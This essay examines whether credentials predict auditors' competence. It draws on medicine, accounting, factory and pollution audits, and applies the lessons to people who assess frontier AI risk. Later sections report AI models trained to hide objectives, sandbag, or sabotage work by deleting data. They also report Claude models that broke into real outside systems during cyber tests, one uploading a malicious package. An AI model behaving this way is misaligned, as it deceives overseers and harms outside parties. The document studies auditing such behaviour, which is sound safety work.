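Patients usually see a doctor's certificate rather than the exam score. Most candidates pass the ABIM exam, so many doctors in the bottom quarter hold the same certificate as those in the top quarter. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reviewed earlier research on the certificates and found no strong support for the assumption that certified or recertified doctors have better patient outcomes. This is compatible with exam scores predicting outcomes, because reducing a score to a pass discards most of the information in it.

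The doctor is also only one influence on a patient's outcome. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. Even a perfect measure of individual doctors would leave most of the variation unexplained.

The ABIM exam can predict outcomes partly because researchers have tested many treatments in trials, so the right answer to a question often doesn't depend on the examiners' opinion. Hospitalists also see the same conditions often, and a question that describes a patient and asks what to do next resembles a decision they make on the ward. Their patients recover or die soon after such decisions, in numbers large enough to reveal small differences between doctors. In Goldman's terms, the exam draws on a track record that other doctors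 built by treating patients.

### What an accountant's licence leaves open

Financial auditing is closer to safety assessment, because an auditor judges whether evidence supports a conclusion. In the United States, licensed accountants lead the audits of public companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, then inspects a sample of these audits on behalf of investors. Its most serious kind of finding is that the auditor issued her opinion without enough evidence, which is the problem Walton's question about backup evidence is meant to detect.

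In 2024 they reviewed parts of more than 800 audits and found this fault in 39% of them, down from 46% the year before, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The rate was 20% at the "Big Four" firms, which audit most of the largest companies, and 52% at eight American firms that are outside the global networks but have enough clients to require yearly inspections.

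These figures probably overstate how often audits in general fall short, since the inspectors pick many audits because they look risky. An auditor can also reach the right conclusion without enough evidence. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is stronger evidence about the accounts than about the auditors, because a company can keep accurate books even if its auditor doesn't check them properly.

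Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with this fault at each of the six firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

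Licensed accountants led the audits at every firm in every year, so the licence can't explain why the rates range from 5% to 86%. PCAOB staff linked the improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and stronger central support. A firm can do all of these things without changing who holds a licence.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on a Columbia Law School blog, calculates that the Big Four's combined rate, which was 8%, would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The article suggests that inspections may have become more lenient, but describes this as speculation because the process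 is confidential.

Other figures don't settle the matter. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's staff found continued improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025, which fits either explanation. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more listed-company audits with faults in 2025 than in 2024. Even in a mature profession with a public inspector, outsiders can struggle to tell whether auditors' judgment is improving.

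The inspections didn't compare licensed auditors with unlicensed ones, who might do much worse, so they don't show that the licence is useless. But a client who knows only that an auditor is licensed can't tell whether her firm's rate is closer to 5% or 86%. The same will be true of the accountants whom California will let audit AI companies under the accounting profession's standards.

### Training and experience in factory audits

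Western brands often pay auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

One study compared audits of the same factory by different teams. The auditing company said it assigned people mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. Differences in the number of violations recorded therefore likely reflect the auditors as well as the factory.

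| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Best-trained team member has taken one more in-house course | 2% more |
| Longest-serving member has been at the company for five years instead of one | About 20% more |
| Somebody on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team has trained for a particular certification scheme | No clear difference |
| Team is all female instead of all male | 6% more |
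| Team is mixed instead of all male | 7% more |
| Somebody on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays instead of the brand | 8% fewer |

The figure for experience follows from the study's published coefficients, which imply that the benefit levels off after roughly nine years.

Auditors with practical training found more violations, while formal qualifications made no clear difference. The practical training consisted of in-house courses on interpreting national labour laws and detecting falsified payrolls. Certification training covered a particular scheme's rules and procedures, such as those of the SA8000 standard for working conditions, so it is the closest equivalent to a lead auditor course for ISO/IEC 42001. Learning how factories hide violations plausibly helps auditors find them more than learning how a standard is organised.

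The result on degrees is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree, so the study can't measure what that degree contributes, and 87% of teams had nobody with a master's.

There was also no verified list of violations to compare the auditors' reports with. Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, and a longer list may include trivial or mistaken ones. However, missed violations are a serious problem in this field. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000 a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

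The average number of violations recorded fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. Each extra course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations, so it would take about four more courses to make up the difference.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half the plants kept this system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied these auditors' pay to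 their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied, and the plants in turn cut their emissions.

Lack of skill can't easily explain the false reports. If the auditors hadn't known how to use their equipment, some readings would have been too high and others too low, rather than clustering just under the limit. The new system mainly changed whom the auditors had to please and whether anyone would catch them lying. It didn't teach them to measure pollution, so most of them could evidently have reported accurately all along.

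An inaccurate audit is therefore weak evidence that the auditor is incompetent. Frontier AI developers in Illinois will also choose and pay their own auditors, and a harder exam would not reduce an auditor's wish to be hired again.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the main results don't show how much each change contributed. The approach also works best when there is a right answer to check against. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same chimney. Somebody could also repeat an AI developer's test, but no instrument can measure whether the test was a good one. Better incentives encourage auditors to use the competence they have, but an honest auditor who doesn't know how to judge a frontier model will still get it wrong.

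### Experts' standing and their accuracy

Experts also make mistakes when they have no client to please, and their colleagues are poor at predicting who will make the fewest. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in subjects such as medicine, ecology and the control of pests and diseases. After brief introductions, the participants rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions in their field.

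Each group then estimated five to ten quantities, such as experimental results that were still unpublished. The participants discussed their answers and gave a second estimate.

Workshop participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between participants' ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, even in groups where most people had just met. More experienced people got higher ratings in every workshop. But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.47 in one workshop to −0.12 in another, and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

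Status probably had some predictive value. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Combining the six results, weighted by group size, gives a correlation of about 0.18. If that is right, status accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

In five of the six workshops, the average of a group's final answers was about as accurate as the most respected member's answers or more so. Discussion also improved average accuracy in all six. A team can therefore gain from hearing several opinions even if it can't tell whose is best, provided the members don't simply copy one another.

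*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar test, in which 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles, ages and employers made no clear difference to their accuracy. People who had published a paper or technical report were somewhat better at judging how uncertain their answers were, a useful skill for a safety assessor.

Almost everyone in these groups knew something about the subject. Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people. A credential that separates ecologists from the general public can therefore help identify better estimators, even though the length of an ecologist's CV is a poor guide to whether she will be more accurate than her colleagues. The questions also required numerical answers, whereas a safety assessor has to read an argument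 and decide whether the evidence supports it.

### When experience turns into skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expert judgment from opposite directions. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuition, while Klein had studied people who make good decisions quickly, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

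- The work must contain regular patterns, so that the signs an expert can observe are reliably connected to what happens next.
- The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those patterns, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because sick babies show similar signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the first condition. In a study of about 15 years by Philip Tetlock, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. More practice wouldn't have helped them much, because political events had too few regular patterns to learn from.

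Confidence in a judgement is not good evidence that the judgement is right. As a young man, Kahneman used interviews and field tests to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident when he made new ones. Anyone who interviews safety assessors could make the same mistake.

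Kahneman and Klein also argue that people are usually expert in some parts of their job and not in others. Financial auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Both professionals and their clients may find it hard to see where the expertise ends. The field in Walton's field question therefore has to be more specific than a job title or even an academic subject.

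In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that people develop expertise in making decisions only under certain conditions.

### Assessors who rarely see a failure

Safety assessors in established industries may meet the condition about patterns. Engineers have spent decades studying how railway interlockings fail, and investigators record what went wrong in each accident. An assessor who reads these records can learn from more failures than she will see herself. Frontier AI is much less regular, because developers change their models and methods every few months, and a warning sign in one model may not indicate a problem in the next.

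Assessors in both fields get poor feedback on their judgements. Mistaken approvals can stay hidden for years. If an assessor rejects a safe system, the developer will probably change or abandon it, so the assessor won't learn that the rejection was wrong.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so passed on the disease he had predicted. Assessors don't usually cause the outcomes they predict, but years without an accident can convince a careless assessor that her methods work. People who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could point to its 30 years of flying.

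Researchers would also find it very hard to repeat Gray's study with safety assessors. Suppose certification halves the risk that a system an assessor approves will cause a disaster, from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 approvals by certified assessors and as many by uncertified ones. With 100 assessors in each group, each approving ten systems a year, the study would take more than 23 years.

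One objection is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, while a safety assessor may have weeks to think. Much of her work does depend on explicit reasoning. For example, she doesn't need to have seen an insulin pump fail to calculate what 400 tests without a failure imply about its reliability, and an exam can test whether she knows how to do that calculation.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that someone will use it. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1971, experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, answered questions about how many cases a study needed. They relied on intuition, made poor choices and failed to apply rules they knew. An assessor also can't calculate whether a list of hazards is complete. To judge this, she needs a sense of what engineers tend to overlook, which she can acquire only if somebody shows her what she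 missed.

How much a credential can show therefore varies from one part of the job to another:

| Task | How the assessor could find out that she was wrong | What a credential could show |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate what a set of test results implies | A colleague repeats the calculation | That she can do it, if the exam used realistic problems |
| Check that staff followed a procedure | Somebody compares her report with the records | That she knows what to look for, but not that she will report it |
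| Notice that a safety case omits a hazard | An accident, another reviewer or a fault planted on purpose | Some skill, if the exam included safety cases with known omissions |
| Decide that a new kind of system is safe enough | Usually only an accident, perhaps years later | Mostly that she agrees with the people who certified her |

A credential is most informative when the exam resembles the work and its right answers come from outcomes rather than opinion. It is also more informative if it reports a score and people who lack the skill often fail. The ABIM exam does well on most of these points, but its certificate doesn't show the score. A certificate in AI auditing might indicate reasonably well whether its holder can check records, and still provide almost no information about whether they can tell when a model is too dangerous to release.

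### Keeping out the worst candidates

Defenders of a weak credential could reply that keeping out the worst assessors is useful enough, even if the credential doesn't identify the best. Gray's study gives this some support, since the doctors in the bottom quarter had more patients die.

How much an easy exam helps depends on what the candidates who pass it can do. Suppose 100 people want to assess safety cases. Twenty would notice a serious but subtle gap in the evidence, 70 know the vocabulary and standards but would miss the gap, and ten know almost nothing. The exam fails those ten and passes the other 90.

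| | Chosen from all 100 | Chosen from the 90 who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assessor knows almost nothing | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that she would miss the gap | 80% | 78% |

The exam is well worth having if most of the harm comes from assessors who know almost nothing and might misread simple instructions or leave out half the assessment. But if the main danger is that assessors miss a subtle gap, the exam barely helps, because most of those who pass would miss it too.

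The exam could even make matters worse if clients stopped doing other checks. Suppose a client who read samples of candidates' past work could find an assessor with a 50% chance of noticing the gap. A client who skipped this step and relied on the certificate would get an assessor with only a 22% chance. If the certificate were compulsory, skilled people who didn't bother to apply could also no longer work as assessors.

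An exam also keeps out only the kind of bad assessor it can detect. In Gujarat, a test of how to measure emissions would have excluded any auditor who couldn't use the equipment, but it would have passed the auditors who knew how to take accurate readings but reported false ones.

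## Can anyone yet test competence in judging frontier model risk?

Nobody can yet test the whole job. Researchers have tested one part of it by hiding a problem in an AI model and checking whether auditors find it. But they ran these exercises mainly to try out auditing methods, and none of the certificates described so far uses one as its exam.

### Five skills in one job

The developer in the earlier example has a model that correctly answered 35% of 200 questions about biological weapons. To judge whether the model is safe to release, an assessor needs at least five skills:

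| Skill | What the assessor has to settle |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the threat | Do the questions cover the steps at which attackers usually fail? |
| Evaluation and elicitation | Is 35% the best the model can do, or would better prompts or tools raise it? |
| Review of safeguards and security | Could users get past the filters, or could a thief copy the model and run it without them? |
| Judgment of a safety case | Does the evidence as a whole support the conclusion? |
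| Safe testing | Could the tests themselves do damage or leak dangerous information? |

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the skills that different assessments require. Someone who repeats a developer's tests must understand AI systems, statistics and the hazard being tested. They may find errors in the original software, or find that a small change in wording alters the result. Someone who reviews a test's design must notice if questions about pathogens measure only general microbiology, or if a hacking exercise measures only skill at puzzles.

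Reviewers of safety cases also need experience with structured arguments. The Forum wants them to catch developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignore unfavourable results, use circular reasoning or underestimate attackers.

Few people have all these skills. The Frontier Model Forum reports that experts who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a hazard "remain scarce". Virologists and machine-learning engineers train for years in different places, and until recently they had little reason to learn each other's work.

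Events in 2026 showed that testing models safely is a skill of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

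An evaluator can be excellent at eliciting a model's hacking ability and still not check whether the test machine can reach the internet. Greater skill at elicitation increases the damage this mistake can do.

### Who does the work, and why people trust them

A handful of outside organisations test frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names four private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies (the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). Many evaluators specialise. METR, for example, tests whether models can do AI research on their own, while Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developers.

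None of these organisations owes its reputation to a certificate. Their reputations come partly from published work, which other researchers can check for mistakes. But evaluators often leave out details a critic would need, such as the exact prompts. The American standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, writes that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

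Evaluators can also point to the models they have tested. This shows experience, but a track record in Goldman's sense consists of correct answers. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do something, outsiders learn that she was wrong only when someone else gets the model to do it. That can happen soon, since thousands of users may start attacking a model's safeguards on the day of its release. Evaluators can therefore build a useful track record on elicitation and safeguards, provided somebody compares their reports with what users later discover.

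Developers also endorse evaluators by choosing them and giving them access. Their choice is some evidence of competence because they know a lot about testing, but they also have an interest in a favourable result. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment, and often get only days. Some developers don't reveal which evaluators they used, so readers can't look into the evaluators' expertise.

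Government institutes get their mandate from the state and don't depend on a developer's fee. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, the testers were engineers, scientists and subject specialists on the institutes' own staff, according to NIST. They tested the model's capabilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development. Membership of an official network is weaker evidence of ability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what ten such institutes did in three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya contributed translations, annotation and analysis, and Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of either running a model.

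Adan and colleagues point out that the missing record doesn't prove an institute lacked the ability, and that Canada may have chosen its role. They regard an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgment about methods and findings, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. Being named on a report doesn't show that an institute meets these conditions.

The wider literature isn't much clearer about who an auditor is. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how AI systems work together with other components, systems and people. Only 44.8% use the word "auditor", and most of those don't specify the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. About two thirds describe several roles that share the work, usually without making clear who leads it. Most of the documents aren't about general-purpose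 models, so they are weak evidence about METR or the government institutes. But this literature defines the auditor's job so loosely that it would be hard to base a job analysis on it.

### Teams, endorsements and an auditor of auditors

A team might have all the necessary skills even if no one person can. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect firms to form consortia or subcontract. For example, a large accounting firm might hire an AI evaluator and a biosecurity group. One lead auditor would coordinate the work and take responsibility for all of it.

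The lead auditor may not understand the specialists' work, as with audit teams under ISO/IEC 42006. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work.

They propose an accreditation programme in two parts. A foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements would then cover specialities such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so a gifted graduate student with no audit experience could take part. Like the tracks that Groves and colleagues recommend, endorsements would help with the field question. Whether they helped with the expertise question would depend on the exam for each one, and the recommendation lists subjects without explaining how to examine them.

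Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects financial audits. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Both checks could expose a careless auditor but would miss an error that both auditors made, which is a real danger while most of the field learns from the same few organisations.

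Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more auditing. Even so, they acknowledge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and that the top two aren't yet feasible.

### What a proficiency test would need

Laboratories already use proficiency tests to find out who gets the right answers. An organiser might send 50 laboratories identical bottles of water containing ten micrograms of lead per litre and ask each to measure the lead. ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard for organisations that run these tests. The organiser has to make sure that the bottles are alike and don't change in the post, decide in advance how to score the results, and prevent laboratories from copying one another.

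A common score is the laboratory's error divided by a standard deviation that the organiser sets for the test. If the standard deviation is 0.5 micrograms and a laboratory reports 11.2 when the correct value is 10, its score is (11.2 − 10)/0.5, or 2.4, whatever degrees its staff have or certificates it holds. By convention, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning and a score of 3 or more calls for action.

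An equivalent for frontier AI would need cases whose right answers the organiser knows. They are easier to make for some skills than for others:

| Skill | A case with a known answer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the threat | A set of test questions, some of which biologists agree are irrelevant to the danger |
| Evaluation and elicitation | A model whose best performance the organiser has already measured |
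| Review of safeguards and security | A filter with a hole that the organiser has left in it |
| Judgment of a safety case | A real safety case with planted errors, like the documents ABB gives its trainee assessors |
| Safe testing | A test environment with a faulty setting that the candidate should notice before she starts |

Some cases must have nothing wrong with them. Otherwise, a candidate who condemns everything would get full marks.

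The test also needs enough cases to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose each candidate must judge whether each of several models has a hidden problem. With five models and a pass mark of four, a candidate who guesses by tossing a coin has a 19% chance of passing, while a skilled candidate with an 80% chance of judging each model correctly has a 74% chance. With 18 models and a pass mark of 13, the guesser's chance falls to 5% and the skilled candidate's rises to 87%.

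A test organiser can copy a model far more easily than it can prepare identical bottles of water for laboratories. But once an auditor learns what was wrong with a model, the organiser can never use it to test her again, and if the answer leaks, the organiser can't use it to test anybody. Water tests avoid this problem because a laboratory that knows last year's lead content still has to measure this year's sample.

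### Exercises with planted flaws

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had trained it to pursue and conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

Later exercises gave very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team examined five models to decide which were concealing their abilities. The team classified only one correctly and wrongly suspected all three harmless models. With a wider choice of methods, it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

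In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher who audits Anthropic's models before release classified all five correctly within two hours. He had help from an AI agent that had already probed the models and scored the transcripts. The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs, and he caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

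These are small numbers. If each verdict were an independent sample of the auditors' work, the uncertainty would look like this:

| Exercise | Correct | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 3 of 4 teams | 19% to 99% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first attempt | 1 of 5 models | 1% to 72% |
| Taylor and colleagues, second attempt | 2 of 5 models | 5% to 85% |
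| Treutlein and colleagues | 5 of 5 models | 48% to 100% |

The gap between the last two exercises is probably due more to the models than to the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did nothing to hide their sabotage, while the other team's opponents had designed the models to mislead it. A certificate that recorded a pass would therefore mean little unless it also described how hard the cases were.

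Researchers can measure competence better in AI auditors than in human ones, because they can erase what an AI agent has learned and start it again. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent found the hidden objective from the 2025 exercise in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic also says that human auditors vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

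Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They ran their AI investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

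Some tools made the investigator worse. When it received summaries of another program's tests, it tended to pursue the suspicions in them and asked the model far fewer questions of its own. Human auditors who start from a developer's test report may make the same mistake, and a proficiency test could check for it by including a misleading report.

Auditors now work with such tools, so a realistic test would have to allow them. The score would then measure the auditor and her tools together, and might no longer apply if she switched to a different agent.

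### Joint testing by governments

The government institutes' joint exercises look more like laboratory comparisons, since several teams test the same model. In the pilot, from October to November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their experts met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. NIST says the aim was to learn about the process of joint testing rather than to produce new results.

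Nobody knew in advance what the model ought to score, so the institutes could tell whether they agreed, but if they disagreed, they couldn't tell which of them was right. Agreement is also weaker evidence of being right when teams coordinate every week, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another.

Comparison can still reveal problems that a single team would miss. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested whether AI agents behaved safely in several languages. In English, agents passed about 40% of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that human markers should record more than a pass or fail, to separate safety from ability. An agent that tries and fails to commit fraud has not behaved safely. Adan and colleagues note that the automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, a fault in the testers' tools rather than the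 model.

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after that one. The institutes have since written down more of what they agree on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice, including how to define an evaluation's objectives and select suitable tests. Examiners could eventually mark candidates against such agreed practice, though a candidate who follows it could still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

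### What planted flaws leave out

Tests that use planted flaws can only cover flaws that somebody has already thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their hidden behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones, because researchers trained each behaviour into its model deliberately and narrowly. An auditor could learn to recognise traces of that training without getting better at noticing problems that arise on their own.

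The final judgment about risk is even harder to test, because it concerns rare events whose true probability nobody knows. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. A government might well ban the model on the first estimate and allow it on the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99.0% under the first estimate and 99.99% under the second, so that record would raise the odds in favor of the second assessor by only about 1%.

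Examiners can test the steps that lead to a risk estimate, such as listing the ways an attacker might succeed and understanding what the tests failed to cover. They can also ask an assessor for probabilities of events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether users will defeat a filter within a month. If she is right about 70% of the time when she says "70%", she is well calibrated on that kind of question, but this doesn't show that she can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk.

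### How quickly competence goes out of date

Frontier models change, so skill at evaluating them may not last for years the way a laboratory's skill at measuring lead does. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Mathematical skill isn't dangerous in itself, but other abilities can rise just as abruptly, and an evaluator who learned the job on models at the lower score may set tasks that are trivial for a current model.

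Renewal periods are much longer than those 14 months:

| Approval | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Membership of the EU's scientific panel | Two years, renewable |
| PECB lead auditor certificate | Three years, renewable without another exam |
| UK Ministry of Defence safety delegation | At most five years |

Someone who earned a PECB certificate in July 2025 can present it until July 2028. That three-year gap matters less for the certificate's own subject, auditing management systems, because the rules change slowly. The Ministry's five-year period may likewise be reasonable for aircraft.

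The skills needed to assess frontier models go out of date at different rates. Statistics and the logic of a safety case will be as useful in ten years as they are now, and much of biology changes slowly. Elicitation skills go out of date fastest, because the best way to get results from one model may not work on its successor. A sensible scheme would retest each skill on its own schedule, perhaps elicitation every six months with a new practical test and statistics every five years.

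Audit findings go out of date even faster than auditors' skills. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each conclusion should list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. The same approach would work for auditors' certificates. A certificate could state that its holder had shown she could elicit the abilities of chatbots available in early 2026. A client who wanted her to test an AI agent in 2027 would then at least know that the certificate did not cover that work.

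### An audit team and a claim about biological weapons

Suppose the developer wants to claim in its safety case that the model gives no serious help to a novice trying to build a biological weapon. It hires a team of five people, all with good credentials. The developer's client, a government department, asks each of them Walton's expertise and field questions.

| Team member | Expertise: what would show real skill? | Field: how much of the claim does it cover? |
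|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor with a PECB certificate and nine years in information security | Reports in which she found faults that others had missed | Whether staff followed the procedure |
| IT auditor with ISACA's AAIA | A flawed test that he has spotted in real work | Whether records and controls are sound |
| Machine-learning researcher who designed a widely used evaluation | Cases where she got more out of a model than its developer had | What the model can do |
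| Virologist with a doctorate and 12 years in the laboratory | Past judgments about which steps defeat beginners, checked against what beginners did | Whether the tests resemble the hard parts of the work |
| Railway safety assessor with a functional safety certificate | Safety cases in which he found planted or real errors | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

The developer supplies three pieces of evidence. The model scored 35% on the 200 questions. In a trial, 20 novices using the model and 20 using only a search engine attempted a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a difficult step, and none succeeded. In a test, the filters blocked 98% of dangerous requests.

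The lead auditor and the IT auditor confirm that these figures match the records. The researcher asks whether the model had the search tool that customers get, and learns that it did not. She repeats the questions with the tool, and the score rises to 52%. The virologist thinks many of the questions are textbook microbiology, so she learns little from either score. She considers the laboratory task well chosen, but she has done such work for 12 years and may no longer remember what confuses a beginner.

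The railway assessor calculates that if none of the 20 people in the trial succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That is far too high to support a claim of no serious help if thousands of people have access to the model. He also calculates that if 98% means each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through, a user who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so someone who knows how people attack filters would have to judge whether the true figure is higher or lower.

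Nobody on the team has that knowledge, and nobody has run trials with human volunteers, though the claim is about what people can do with the model. By asking the field question about each part of the claim, the client finds that the team lacks two specialists, even though its certificates make it look strong.

The developer could add them, or the team could sign a narrower statement that staff followed the procedure, the filters blocked 98% of the requests in one test, and a small trial found no sign that the model helped with one task. As it stands, the lead auditor would sign a conclusion about biology and human behaviour because she is responsible for the whole audit, although her expertise covers the smallest part of it.

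### The credentials against five criteria

A credential that showed competence in judging frontier risk would have to cover the right field and include a practical test based on cases with known answers. It would also need evidence that people who do well on the test judge real cases better, and it would have to be updated as models change.

| Credential | Right field | Practical test | Known answers | Evidence of predictive power | Currency |
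|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECB lead auditor | No, management systems | No | Yes, on auditing | None known | Weak: renewal without an exam |
| ISACA AAIA | Partly, AI in general | No | Yes, on AI auditing | None known | Syllabus from 2025 |
| Functional safety certificates | Partly, safety engineering | Mostly written exams | Yes, on the standards | None known | Tied to a standard from 2010 |
| ABB's approval of its own assessors | No, industrial safety systems | Yes | Yes, planted errors | None reported | Not designed for AI |
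| American accountant's licence | No | Not on AI | Not on AI | Weak: fault rates from 5% to 86% at firms with licensed auditors | Not designed for AI |
| Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits | No, management systems | Yes, observed audits | No | None known | Yearly checks |
| "Adequately qualified" under the EU Code | Yes | Not required | No | None known | Good: a fresh choice for each assessment |
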